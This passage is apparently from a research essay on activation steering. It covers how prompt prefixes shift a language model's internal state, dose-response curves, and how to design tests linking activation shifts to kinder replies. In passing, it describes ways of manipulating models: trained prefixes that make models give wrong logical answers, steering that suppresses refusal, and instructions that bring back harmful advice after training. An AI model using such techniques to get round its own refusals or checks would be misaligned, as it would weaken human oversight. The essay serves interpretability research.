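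Telling a model not to think about the word usually raised the cosine too, though by less. A score based on this direction would therefore be positive for both instructions, even though they are opposites. Lindsey gave the models an exact sentence to write, which left them no room to mention aquariums. A kindness prefix before an open question gives the model much more freedom, so an internal shift that doesn't appear in the reply is probably less common there. Still, the experiment shows that a model can represent what a prompt mentions and keep it out of its reply.

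### What steering evidence can support about a prefix

Successful steering shows that a change along a direction, at a particular layer and strength, can change a particular behaviour in that model. If a prefix causes a similar shift at the same layer, it plausibly affects behaviour partly through that shift. This supports the Arena's approach, since Season 2 measured prefixes at layer 24, where steering worked. A score from layer 48 would be much less trustworthy, even if a probe could detect kindness accurately there.

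The steering results don't show how much of a prefix's effect passes through the shift, because none of the experiments above kept a prefix in place while moving the state back to its original position along the direction. If the text were still just as kind with the Arena's leading string in place and the shift reversed, the shift would be unnecessary. Steering at a strength of about 0.11 without the string would test whether the shift is enough by itself. For now, the shift is a credible partial cause of the kinder text, but the string's emotional words and its many other effects on the state could account for most of the change.

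## Does a larger shift bring a larger change?

If a shift along a kindness direction helps to make replies kinder, we would expect a larger shift to make them kinder still. But the relationship need not be linear, and a real effect can be undetectable for small shifts, grow quickly for medium ones and reverse for large ones. Most of the evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's activations and vary its size. There is much less evidence about the size of shifts caused by prefixes.

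### Why equal pushes have unequal effects

A push that adds 20 percentage points to a behaviour at 40 percent can't do the same at 95 percent, because no probability can exceed 100 percent. Log odds have no such limit. If p is the probability of a behaviour, its log odds are L = log(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 50 percent has log odds of 0, and rarer behaviours have negative log odds. The sigmoid function turns log odds back into a probability:

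p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

Suppose each unit of dose adds one unit to the log odds. Three prompts with different starting points would respond like this:

| Dose | Log odds start at −6 | Start at −0.5 | Start at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 38% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 62% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 97% | 99.97% |
| 8 | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A shift of one unit raises the rate of the behaviour from 0.25 to 0.67 percent on the first prompt and from 38 to 62 percent on the second. Someone rating a hundred replies to each prompt would probably miss the first change but almost certainly notice the second. At larger shifts, the first prompt is affected more. Going from 4 units to 8 raises the rate by 76 percentage points on the first prompt and by only 3 on the second.

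The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the behaviour, so a small change in the logit changes that probability most when it is near 50 percent. Two studies of the same prefix could therefore report quite different effects just because they used prompts with different starting probabilities.

### A model of belief

Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula of this kind that covers both steering and examples in the prompt. They treat a language model's answers as if they expressed a belief about which of two concepts applies. One concept, c, might be a narcissistic persona, and the other, c′, is its absence. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of c after a prompt x are

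log [P(c|x) / P(c′|x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x|c) / P(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the belief before any evidence, which they write as b. The second is the evidence from the prompt, which here contains N questions answered the way a narcissist would answer them. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. In practice, each further example usually adds less than the one before. If the nth example adds A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

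A × (1 + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α) ≈ [A / (1 − α)] × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

Steering enters through the linear representation hypothesis. If a logistic probe can read the belief from an activation v, the log odds equal w·v plus a constant. Steering with strength m replaces v with v + md, which adds m(w·d). Since w and d are fixed, the addition is a constant a = w·d for each unit of strength, whatever the prompt. Putting the parts together gives

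log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The sigmoid then converts the result into the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

The formula predicts sudden switches. Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds without steering are √N − 6. The probability is 0.7 percent after one example, 1.8 percent after four, 12 percent after 16 and 88 percent after 64. Someone who stopped at four examples would have seen almost no sign of what was coming. The switch happens where the log odds are zero, at

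N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With these numbers, N* is 36 without steering. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers it to 25, and steering that adds 3 lowers it to 9. With no examples in the prompt, the stronger steering would raise the probability only from 0.25 percent to 4.7 percent, so a test without examples could make it look harmless.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They used up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths, fitted the four constants at some of the strengths, and predicted behaviour at the others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation between predicted and actual switching points (N*) was 0.97. The fit was about as good for Llama-3.1-70B and two other models. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas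 that the model already tended to match.

These excellent fits are stronger evidence that the formula describes the curves than that it can forecast new ones. Many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so a held-out strength often lay between two that the researchers had used for fitting. The fit also applies to averages over 100 random sets of examples, and individual prompts may depart from it. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

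The formula has no term for the shift that a prefix causes, though its derivation suggests one. If the belief can be read from w·v, anything that changes w·v, whether an injected vector or a sentence, should change the log odds by the same amount. A prefix's shift, measured as a projection, would then predict behaviour very well. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test this. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, examples in the prompt brought behaviour closer to steered behaviour while the activations moved further from the steered ones, which is a reason to doubt that the prediction holds exactly.

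### The same push near a boundary and far from it

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured how much the starting point matters. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number from 1 to 30 and increased the activation of one neuron just before the answer. This is a much narrower intervention than moving the state along a value direction, but the researchers could control it precisely. The model's usual answer was 17. With one wording, its close rival was 15, which starts with the same digit, so they recorded the log odds of 7 against 5 as the second digit:

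| Prompt | Log odds before | Log odds after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." | 0.39 | −0.03 | 17 became 15 |
| "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive." | 10.93 | 10.57 | stayed 17 |

The internal shift lowered the log odds by similar amounts in the two cases, 0.42 and 0.36. Under the first prompt, the odds fell from about 1.5 to 1 in favour of 7 to slightly below even. Under the second, they fell from about 56,000 to 1 to about 39,000 to 1, a change too small to notice in the answers.

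Huang and Liu also varied the dose under the first prompt. The log odds fell gradually, but the answer stayed at 17 up to 0.875 of the full dose and changed to 15 at the full dose. So the same experiment shows a gradual or a sudden change, depending on whether the researcher records probabilities or answers.

The first prompt was chosen because its answer switched, so it doesn't show how common switches are. Switches seem to have been rare. In the other 17 of the 18 wordings, the answers "17" and "15" started at least 3 units apart, and the edit changed that gap by only 0.28 units on average.

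An accurate estimate of the push on the log odds can still predict the wrong answer. For each of the 18 prompts, Huang and Liu estimated the edit's effect from the other 17. These estimates reduced the error in the predicted probabilities by 89 percent compared with assuming no change. But for the prompt whose answer switched, the estimate kept "17" narrowly ahead. Even if a prefix's activation shift predicted its push equally well, a developer would still need to know how close each prompt was to the boundary to predict whether its answer would change.

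Real choices also have more than two options, so an option can gain on one alternative and still become less probable overall. Under the first prompt, the edit raised the log odds of 17 against 23 by 0.40, but the probability of 17 fell from 60 to 49 percent because the log odds of 15 against 23 rose more. Similarly, a prefix could raise the odds of kind replies against cruel ones and still make kind replies less common, if it raised the odds of evasive replies more.

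### What goes wrong at high doses

The belief model applies only within a limited range of strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen over the full range in a simplified language model. They let M(z) stand for how much more probable a token z is, on a log scale, in texts that express a concept than in texts that don't. In their model, steering with strength s multiplies each token's original probability p₀(z) by an exponential factor, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

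p(z) ∝ p₀(z) × exp(s × M(z))

Suppose a model has only three possible next words, with M = 1 for "gentle", M = 2 for "loving" and M = 0 for "the":

| Strength | "gentle" | "loving" | "the" | Both kind words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 30.5% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 90.5% | 2.9% | 97.1% |

As steering gets stronger, "gentle" becomes more common and then less common, because "loving" has a larger M and eventually replaces it. The combined frequency of the two kind words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. A researcher who counted only "gentle" would conclude that strong steering had backfired, when the model was producing "loving" almost every time, which is a different kind of failure.

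The loss in quality follows a different curve. At low strengths, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so a tenth of the strength does about a hundredth of the damage. A weak injection can therefore change behaviour with very little loss in quality. At very high strengths, the injected vector is much larger than the original activation. The model rescales its activations to a standard size before using them, so almost all that remains is the injected direction, and the output stops depending on what the user asked.

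Taimeskhanov and colleagues found these patterns in eleven real models. The S-shape had some exceptions, where strong steering made punctuation the most probable continuation and the concept became rarer. Bigelow and colleagues also saw a breakdown at very high strengths, where the rate of persona-matching answers went to 50 percent even after many examples. "Yes" and "No" fit the persona equally often in their test, so we would expect 50 percent from a model whose answers no longer depend on the question.

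Broken outputs can also create a false dose-response curve. Suppose half of the prompts get replies rated 5 for kindness and the other half get replies rated 3, for an average of 4. A high dose then turns every reply in the second half into gibberish, and the researcher leaves those out because nobody can rate them. The average rises to 5, although no reply became kinder. Fan's averages at the highest injection dose may be distorted in this way, because about a quarter of those runs had no usable answers.

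### Curves that differ between models and prompts

Two closely related models can respond very differently to steering, even at doses that leave their output coherent. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar built a direction for cognitive bias from problems with a tempting wrong answer. When steered, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the tempting answer 31 percent of the time at one end of the dose range and 69 percent at the other, a total change of 37.5 points. The rate always moved as expected as the dose increased, and none of the outputs was incoherent.

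In log odds, that is a move from about −0.8 to +0.8, where the sigmoid is steep. The same move centred on a rate of 0.25 percent would have raised the rate only from about 0.1 to 0.5 percent. So the 37.5-point increase reflects a good choice of problems as well as an effective direction.

The researchers then tried the method on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. They steered it at four layers, and the rate of tempting answers fluctuated without a steady trend, with a total range of 5 points at one layer. A probe could still detect the bias distinction in this model's activations. The model also still gave the tempting answer to many of the problems, so the rate could have risen or fallen.

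Liu and Sreedhar conclude only that a fixed direction at a standard strength can control one model and fail to control a related one. A greater strength, or one that changed as the model reasoned, might have worked. In a variant that steered the model near its final answer, steering barely changed its predictions, which suggests that the strength was too low. A flat curve can mean either that the direction has no effect or that all the strengths tested fell on the flat part of the sigmoid.

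Averages can also hide prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which is equivalent to log odds, so ceiling and floor effects can't explain the reversals.

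This conflicts with the derivation of the belief model, in which one unit of steering adds the same amount to the log odds of every prompt. The formula can still fit averages well, because the average response may be regular even if a third of the prompts respond in the opposite direction. But if many prompts respond that way for a given behaviour, stronger steering would probably make the replies to those prompts even worse while the average continued to improve.

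Braun and colleagues found that steering tended to work well for a behaviour when the activation differences between the positive and negative examples in each pair pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. The second result is compatible with Padia's finding that separation did not indicate which layer to steer, because Braun and colleagues compared behaviours at a single layer.

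The study also suggests that a single number may not capture how far a model has shifted towards a behaviour. Vectors made for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompts performed about equally well, yet their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. When the cosine is 0.07, a large shift along one vector is almost no shift along the other.

### Half-maximal dose

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models at many strengths, both in ordinary chat and as agents that work through a task with tools. Pinto shows that researchers can be badly misled when they compare two settings by the ratio of the steering effects at a single strength, as they often do.

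A better summary is the half-maximal dose, which pharmacologists use to compare drugs. It is the dose at which an effect reaches half of its maximum. Suppose the effect of a dose x is x²/(x² + E²), where E is the half-maximal dose, and that E is 20 in chat and 10 for the agent:

| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect as agent | Agent effect divided by chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 20% | 3.4 |
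| 10 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 80% | 94% | 1.2 |

The two settings differ only in that the agent needs half the dose, but the ratio of effects could be 3.4 or 1.2, depending on where the researcher measured it.

The real curves were less tidy. In all five comparisons that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others, so the same model would look more responsive as an agent in one study and less responsive in the next. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio ran from 10 down to 0.8. At particular doses, this model and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same ratio (1.04 and 1.00), even though their half-maximal doses had moved in opposite directions:

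| Model and type of steering | Half-maximal dose in chat | As agent | Agent dose divided by chat dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inducing | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, inducing | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B, suppressing refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inducing | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inducing | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |

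Only the last column is comparable across models, because a unit of dose means something different in each. Gemma's half-maximal dose fell by 886 units and Qwen2.5-7B's by 12 when inducing, but the proportional changes were almost identical. Four of the six rows show clear decreases, which is fairly strong evidence that agents can need a smaller dose. Only Llama's results suggest that an agent can need a larger one, and they are no longer clear when Pinto leaves out the highest doses, where the readings are less reliable.

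A seventh comparison shows how incoherent text can produce a false shift. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B as an agent to induce the behaviour, the behaviour's rate rose to 99.5 percent at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43. Between those doses, the share of coherent outputs fell from 23 percent to about 1 percent. The fitting program included this drop in the fit and produced a falling S-curve instead of a rising one. That put the half-maximal dose at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat, an apparent shift of +20.4. Using the dose at which the observed curve first passed halfway gave a shift of −3.6. Pinto accepts neither number and excludes the comparison, although +20.4 would have been the largest shift in that direction.

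A half-maximal dose is reliable only if the text is still coherent at that dose and the researcher has tested both lower and higher doses. Even then, it describes only one point on the curve, and the curves for chat and agent had different shapes in three of five comparisons.

### When the dose is a prefix's own shift

All the curves so far involve injecting a vector, editing a neuron or varying the number of examples. Cheng and Kriegeskorte point out that steering studies rarely derive their interventions from the changes that natural prompts cause. The Steering Arena study of generated text is still the main evidence on whether a prefix with a larger activation shift changes behaviour more, and its raters agreed on the effect of only one of the seven prefixes.

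Seven prefixes are very few to fit a curve to, and the curvature of the sigmoid makes their effects on probability harder to interpret. Suppose the leading string, which has a score of 0.108, adds 2 units to the log odds of a kind reply, and the kindness instruction, which has a score of 0.040, adds a proportional 0.75. If the log odds start at −3, the string raises the probability of a kind reply by 22 percentage points and the instruction raises it by 5. If they start at +1, the string again adds 22 points, but the instruction adds 12. In both cases, the change in log odds is proportional to the score. An instruction whose effect on probability seems too weak or too strong for its score is therefore poor evidence against a link, unless we also know the starting log odds.

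The two most extreme prefixes have scores about equally far from zero but had opposite effects on repetitive loops, so the text's coherence can't depend only on the size of the shift. Increasing the strength of an injected vector eventually makes the text incoherent. A prefix can make the text less or more coherent through its effects on the rest of the state, which the score doesn't measure.

Two other studies come close to the question but don't answer it. The system prompts in *Neural Transparency* requested traits at different levels. The requested level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the activation score for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34 percent for hallucination (making things up). Shorter prompts also had larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so wording can change the score even when the request stays the same. Without ratings of the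 replies, we can't tell whether behaviour would change with the score or with the request.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured changes in activations and outputs in 17 models under 20 prompt conditions. In models where prompts changed the activations through more of the layers, the outputs also differed more from one prompt to another, with a rank correlation of 0.76. However, this correlation is across models, and a model that is sensitive to prompts in general would score high on both measures. We therefore can't use it to predict which of two prefixes will have the larger effect on one model. The paper also compared outputs by how much wording they shared, so a change of format could count for as much as a change from kind to cruel.

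Steering experiments give some reason to expect that small shifts matter. Berg and Kaiser detected an effect on the model's preferences even when they injected a vector about a hundredth as long as a typical activation, and a prefix doesn't need to cause a shift of some minimum size before the log odds change. But they measured log odds, and most prompts may start too far from a decision boundary for a shift that small to change the text a reader sees.

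## How should the link between shift and behaviour be tested?

The Steering Arena study compared seven prefixes and a condition with no prefix, which gives only eight data points. With so few, a correlation between score and kindness has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so a study of that size would miss most links worth knowing about. Researchers need about 360 prefixes and 36,000 replies to have a good chance of finding a weaker link or showing that there isn't one. That many replies is feasible with an openly released model, since Jonnalagadda's experiments with notes about testing took 32,170 runs.

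### Fixing the claim in advance

Researchers should start with a claim that the data could contradict, such as "among prefixes of the same kind, those with larger activation shifts make replies kinder". They should also choose a smallest effect of interest, which is the weakest link they would still care about. A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable choice, because below that the shift would explain less than 9 percent of the variance in behaviour between prefixes. A developer who wanted to measure shifts instead of testing replies would need a much stronger correlation.

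Before generating any replies, researchers should choose the layer, direction, prompts, rating instructions and exclusion rules, write the analysis as a program, and publish all of it. They should also name a second score in advance, because a cosine at one token may capture too little of the state. Akar searched for strings that would make Gemma-2-2B answer in German and compared three targets for the search. Strings found by targeting a certain cosine at one token worked on 40 percent of prompts. Targeting it at several tokens raised this to 53 percent, and matching whole activations raised it to 87 percent.

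Pinto shows why researchers should first try the analysis program on invented data. An audit of its preregistered plan found that the plan included outcomes none of the code could have reported, and that a required comparison with random directions had never been run. For a study of prefixes, researchers could invent many datasets, half with a correlation of 0.3 and half with none. The program should find a significant correlation in about 80 percent of the first half and 5 percent of the second. Pinto also reports that its preregistered method for forecasting how steering would change between chat and agents failed on new data.

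### Three families of prefixes

The sample of prefixes should include instructions that name the behaviour ("respond with compassion"), incidental cues that don't name it ("You are two months old."), and strings found by a search. Pooling these types could create a false link. Suppose the instructions all score near 0.03 and raise kindness by about 0.2 points, while the strings found by a search all score near 0.10 and raise it by about 0.5. The pooled correlation would be high even if the score were unrelated to kindness within each type.

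Researchers should therefore analyse each family separately and make the families overlap in score. To do this, they can save early, low-scoring strings from searches that raise the score, and also run searches that lower it. *Minimizing Targeted Activations* (Mody, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts a search for fluent prompts so that it pushes a chosen internal feature towards zero.

There is direct evidence that optimised text puts a model into an unusual state. *Intriguing properties of language models* describes a simple classifier that distinguished optimised prompts from their paired natural prompts using a few features of the last token's activation. Removing such features did not consistently affect the optimised prompts more than the natural ones, so the difference may not matter for behaviour. Even so, a line relating shift to behaviour that was fitted to instructions might not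 apply to optimised text.

Running many searches from different starting points and keeping one string from each would give a better set of prefixes than reusing the 618 Season 2 entries that Steering Arena rescored. Those entries are convenient, but many of the optimised ones are near-copies of each other from a single search, so they would count as far fewer independent prefixes than their number suggests.

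Some of the optimised strings should be readable, so that researchers can separate the effects of optimisation from those of gibberish. Saini and colleagues penalised improbable text during their search. *ContextBench* keeps only text whose average surprise per token falls in the range typical of human writing, a measure that had a 0.94 correlation with people's ratings of fluency. Akar had another language model rewrite the string as readable text halfway through the search, then let the search continue. This raised the share of new prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered in German from 73 to 97 percent.

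Someone still has to read the results, because a search can find shortcuts. In one *ContextBench* task, the search had to make "rash" a likely description of a politician's health plan. It inserted "shingles" and "fever", which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely instead.

### Matched controls

A control should share as much as possible with the prefix except the shift. Each of these controls tests a different rival explanation:

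| Control | What stays the same | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same tokens in other orders | Vocabulary and length | The words make replies kinder in any order |
| Paraphrases with different scores | Meaning and length | The model follows the meaning, whatever the shift |
| Prefixes that move the state as far, but not along d | Total displacement | Any large disturbance makes replies kinder |
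| Strings searched against other directions | Search method and score reached | The search changes behaviour, whatever its target |

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) is a good example of how to test this link. Chen gave language models syllogisms such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P" and asked whether the conclusion followed. Chen trained soft prefixes, which are lists of vectors placed before the prompt's token vectors, to make a model change its correct answers to wrong ones. Logic determines the correct answer, so the ratings could not be disputed.

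Chen compared each trained prefix with a random one of the same length, with vectors of the same size. On logical forms not used in training, the trained prefixes made Gemma 4 31B call 56 percent of valid arguments invalid with new wordings and 54 percent with rephrased prompts. The random prefixes did so less than 1 percent of the time. In another model, Chen picked the best 20 of 1,000 random prefixes, and even these worked much less well on new forms. So neither the presence of strange vectors nor lucky selection from many candidates explains the effect. But Chen trained the prefixes on the model's answers, so the study is more useful for choosing controls than for judging whether activation shifts predict behaviour.

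Random text can be a much stronger baseline in other tasks. *Strings from the Library of Babel*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues, tested prompts containing randomly chosen tokens on text classification. They performed within 1 percent of earlier methods in which language models improved their own prompts. A study of optimised prefixes should therefore compare them with the best of many random strings, selected by how kind the model's responses are on a separate set of prompts.

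Chen also shuffled the order of the trained vectors. This removed most of the effect in Gemma, weakened it in Qwen3.6 and left much of it in Qwen3-8B, so testing a single shuffled string on one model would provide little evidence. Researchers could shuffle the 19 words of the Arena's leading string into 100 different orders. These strings would contain the same words but probably have different scores. If kindness varies with the score across them, the words alone can't explain the differences, although order might also affect the model in ways that d doesn't capture.

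Paraphrases provide the same kind of test for instructions. *Neural Transparency* found that wording can change a score even when the request stays the same, so it should be easy to find pairs of instructions that mean the same thing but score differently. If the higher-scoring version usually produces kinder replies, that is better evidence that the shift predicts behaviour than a comparison between a kind instruction and a cruel one.

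Controls should match the tested string in total displacement, because a large enough push can change behaviour even in a random direction. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), steering along each of three random directions at moderate strength left 29 or 30 of 30 refusals intact. At four times that strength, where the push was larger than the state itself, one of the three directions turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers. The Arena's controls only roughly matched the leading string's total displacement. Researchers could instead measure the displacement of several thousand candidates and pick controls within 5 percent of the string's.

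*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses a stricter control for steering, which keeps the size of the change at every token and replaces only the direction with a random one. It reports selectivity, the size of the intended direction's effect divided by the size of the random direction's effect. A selectivity of 1 means the choice of direction made no difference. The ratio becomes unstable when the random effect is close to zero, so researchers should also report the difference between the effects.

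### Strings searched against other directions

The most important control missing from the Arena is a string optimised to shift the model's internal state along a different direction. Researchers can't assume that such strings have no effect on behaviour, since those that Saini and colleagues tested made falsehoods noticeably more common.

To run this control, they would choose a random direction u, use the same search as for d until the cosine with u had risen by the same amount (0.1077 for the leading string), and rate the replies in the same way. The tools exist, and *Evolutionary prompt optimization* mentions that the paper introducing one fluent search method also considered maximising random directions in the residual stream.

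Three random directions, a common number, are too few. If the choice of direction made no difference, the string aimed at d would still have one chance in four of producing the kindest replies. With 19 random directions, that chance falls to one in 20. Researchers should also repeat the search for a string aimed at d from several starting points, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky string.

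A purely random direction may be an unfair comparison. Activations vary a lot along some directions but very little along most others, so a search may struggle to reach the required score, and if it falls short, the two strings no longer match. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes a useful alternative, a probe trained on shuffled labels. For the Arena, this would mean swapping the "better" and "worse" labels in a random half of the 135 pairs and retraining the probe. The new direction would come from the same texts and method but would no longer separate kind responses from unkind ones. Directions for unrelated concepts, such as indoor versus outdoor, would also be good comparisons.

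### Choosing and rating the replies

The test prompts should give the model room to be kind without being about kindness. For example, the model might answer a beginner's question about broken code, or decide as a customer service agent whether to waive a late fee. Raters could judge the text of the answer about code, and the fee decision would show whether the prefix changes what the model does as well as its tone.

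If the measured behaviour hardly varies, its correlation with an internal shift can be weak even when the two are linked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a probe for whether a model is under evaluation with a judge's rating, from 0 to 3, of whether the model mentions this. The correlation across prompts was below 0.19 in all six models, although steering along the probe's direction raised the ratings by 0.2 to 1.5 points. But the judge rated at least 93.9 percent of the outputs as 0. If 6 percent of outputs mention evaluation, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a rank correlation of only about 0.41 with the mentions. The weak correlation is therefore partly due to the lack of variation in the ratings.

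Each judge should see one reply at a time and rate the unprefixed replies only once. The change for every prefix is then measured from the same baseline, so an error in that baseline moves all the changes equally and can't alter their correlation with the shift, unlike errors from the drifting baseline in the Arena study. If people also rate five replies per prefix, or 1,800 in total, researchers can check the model judges against those ratings separately for each family.

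A coherence screen needs a rule for excluding whole prefixes rather than only individual replies. For example, researchers could leave a prefix out of the kindness analysis if more than 10 percent of its replies are incoherent, and report how many prefixes this removes. They could also repeat the analysis with every incoherent reply given the lowest rating, and again with the highest. In one test, a program couldn't interpret 72 to 79 percent of Gemma's generated answers, and Chen similarly declined to report a result from the rest.

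Coherent replies may not show that a prefix had the intended effect. In Chen's study, adding a fixed bonus to the score of the wrong answer, with no prefix, reversed 75 to 78 percent of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6. The trained prefixes reversed 72 to 90 percent, so much of their effect could be a broad preference for one answer. Similarly, a prefix meant to make the model kinder could make it agree with everyone, so some test prompts should call for disagreement, such as a message from a friend who plans to drive home after drinking.

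### How many prefixes and replies

Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning that a real effect of the chosen size would produce a significant result four times out of five. To compare two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent replies they need in each condition is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5 percent significance level and the 80 percent power. In the earlier log-odds example, detecting the rise from 0.25 to 0.67 percent takes about 4,000 replies per condition, and detecting the rise from 38 to 62 percent takes about 60.

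A pilot without prefixes can identify prompts where the behaviour is neither rare nor almost certain. Results from these prompts apply only to close decisions, so a developer worried about rare cruelty would still need a larger sample. When the model chooses between two short answers, researchers can read the probabilities directly from the model instead of sampling.

These figures are for testing one prefix. For a claim about prefixes in general, the prefix is the unit of analysis. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), whose work *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites, described the neglect of this issue as a pervasive problem in social psychology, where researchers often generalised from a few stimuli. Suppose k prefixes each receive m replies. The standard error of their average effect is

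SE = √(τ²/k + σ²/(km))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the prefixes' true effects and σ is the standard deviation of the changes in individual replies to one prefix. With τ = 0.3 and σ = 1, 10,000 replies could give either of these results:

| Prefixes | Replies for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.032 |

An analysis that treated all 10,000 replies as independent would give a standard error of 0.010 in both cases. Using the same prompts for every prefix adds a similar term for differences between prompts, so the study needs many prefixes and many prompts.

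In one of Chen's tests, eight trained prefixes reversed an average of 85 percent of Qwen3.6's correct answers. The 95 percent interval was 79 to 92 percent when Chen accounted only for the choice of logical forms, but widened to 60 to 100 percent when Chen also accounted for the choice of prefixes.

For a correlation r across prefixes, the sample size comes from Fisher's transformation:

z(r) = ½ log[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

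n ≈ [(1.96 + 0.84) / z(r)]² + 3

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 (a Fisher z of 0.31) requires about 85 prefixes. Testing three families gives three chances of a false positive. Dividing the 5 percent significance level by three corrects for this but raises the requirement to about 113 prefixes per family, so 120 leaves room for a few exclusions.

With 100 prompts per prefix and the same τ and σ, the reliability of the behavioural measure would be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. If the measure of the shift is equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.33 would appear as 0.3. Three families of 120 prefixes, with 100 prompts per prefix, would require 36,000 replies. The controls would add perhaps another 36,000.

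### Comparison with a reader's guess

Before anyone generates replies, several people and a capable language model should read each prefix and a few of the prompts, and predict how much kinder the replies will become. One measure of what the shift adds to these guesses is the partial correlation between shift S and behaviour B once we know the guess G:

r(SB given G) = [r(SB) − r(SG) × r(GB)] / √[(1 − r(SG)²)(1 − r(GB)²)]

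A shift that has a correlation of 0.5 with behaviour can add very little to the guess or quite a lot, depending on how strongly the shift and the guess are correlated. Suppose the guess has a correlation of 0.7 with behaviour. If the shift and the guess have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the partial correlation between shift and behaviour, controlling for the guess, is only 0.14, and detecting it would take about 400 prefixes. If they have a correlation of 0.3, the partial correlation is 0.43.

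Researchers should average guesses from many readers, because a single reader's guess is a noisy measure of the prefix's meaning. If the shift also partly reflects that meaning, it will seem to add information that a more careful reader would already have. As a final check, researchers can compare forecasts with and without the shift on prefixes not used in the fitting.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on harmful advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every example. This procedure, called inoculation prompting, tends to confine the bad behaviour to prompts that include the instruction. Without any instruction, the trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies 1.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 48.1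 percent with the original instruction. Other instructions brought the behaviour back to varying degrees.

For each instruction, Kwon and colleagues measured the cosine between the model's state just before the reply and its average state on the training examples. They compared this with a rival predictor, the similarity between the two instructions according to a separate text-embedding model. In another experiment, the behaviour was writing in capital letters. The rank correlations with behaviour were:

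| Behaviour and model | Similarity of states | Similarity of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful replies, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This is good evidence that a prompt's effect on a model's state can predict behaviour across prompts. The study follows two of the recommendations above by treating the prompt as the unit of analysis and using different questions to measure the states and the behaviour. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which can exaggerate the result unless the layer is chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another. Such exaggeration is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for capital letters.

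The rival predictor was weak, however, because a person would know that "You give bad advice" encourages bad advice, even if it hardly resembles the original instruction. Training had also tied the behaviour to the state that the instruction produces. An ordinary model has not been trained this way with a kindness direction, so its link could be much weaker. Kwon and colleagues also compared whole states, while an activation shift uses only one direction.

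### Moving the state back

To find out whether the shift carries the effect, researchers can leave the prefix in the prompt and undo only the movement along d. If h is the state with the prefix, h₀ is the state without it and d has length one, the corrected state is

h′ = h − [(h · d) − (h₀ · d)] d

If the replies lose much of their added kindness, the position along d helped cause it. A change of the same size along a random direction should have little effect.

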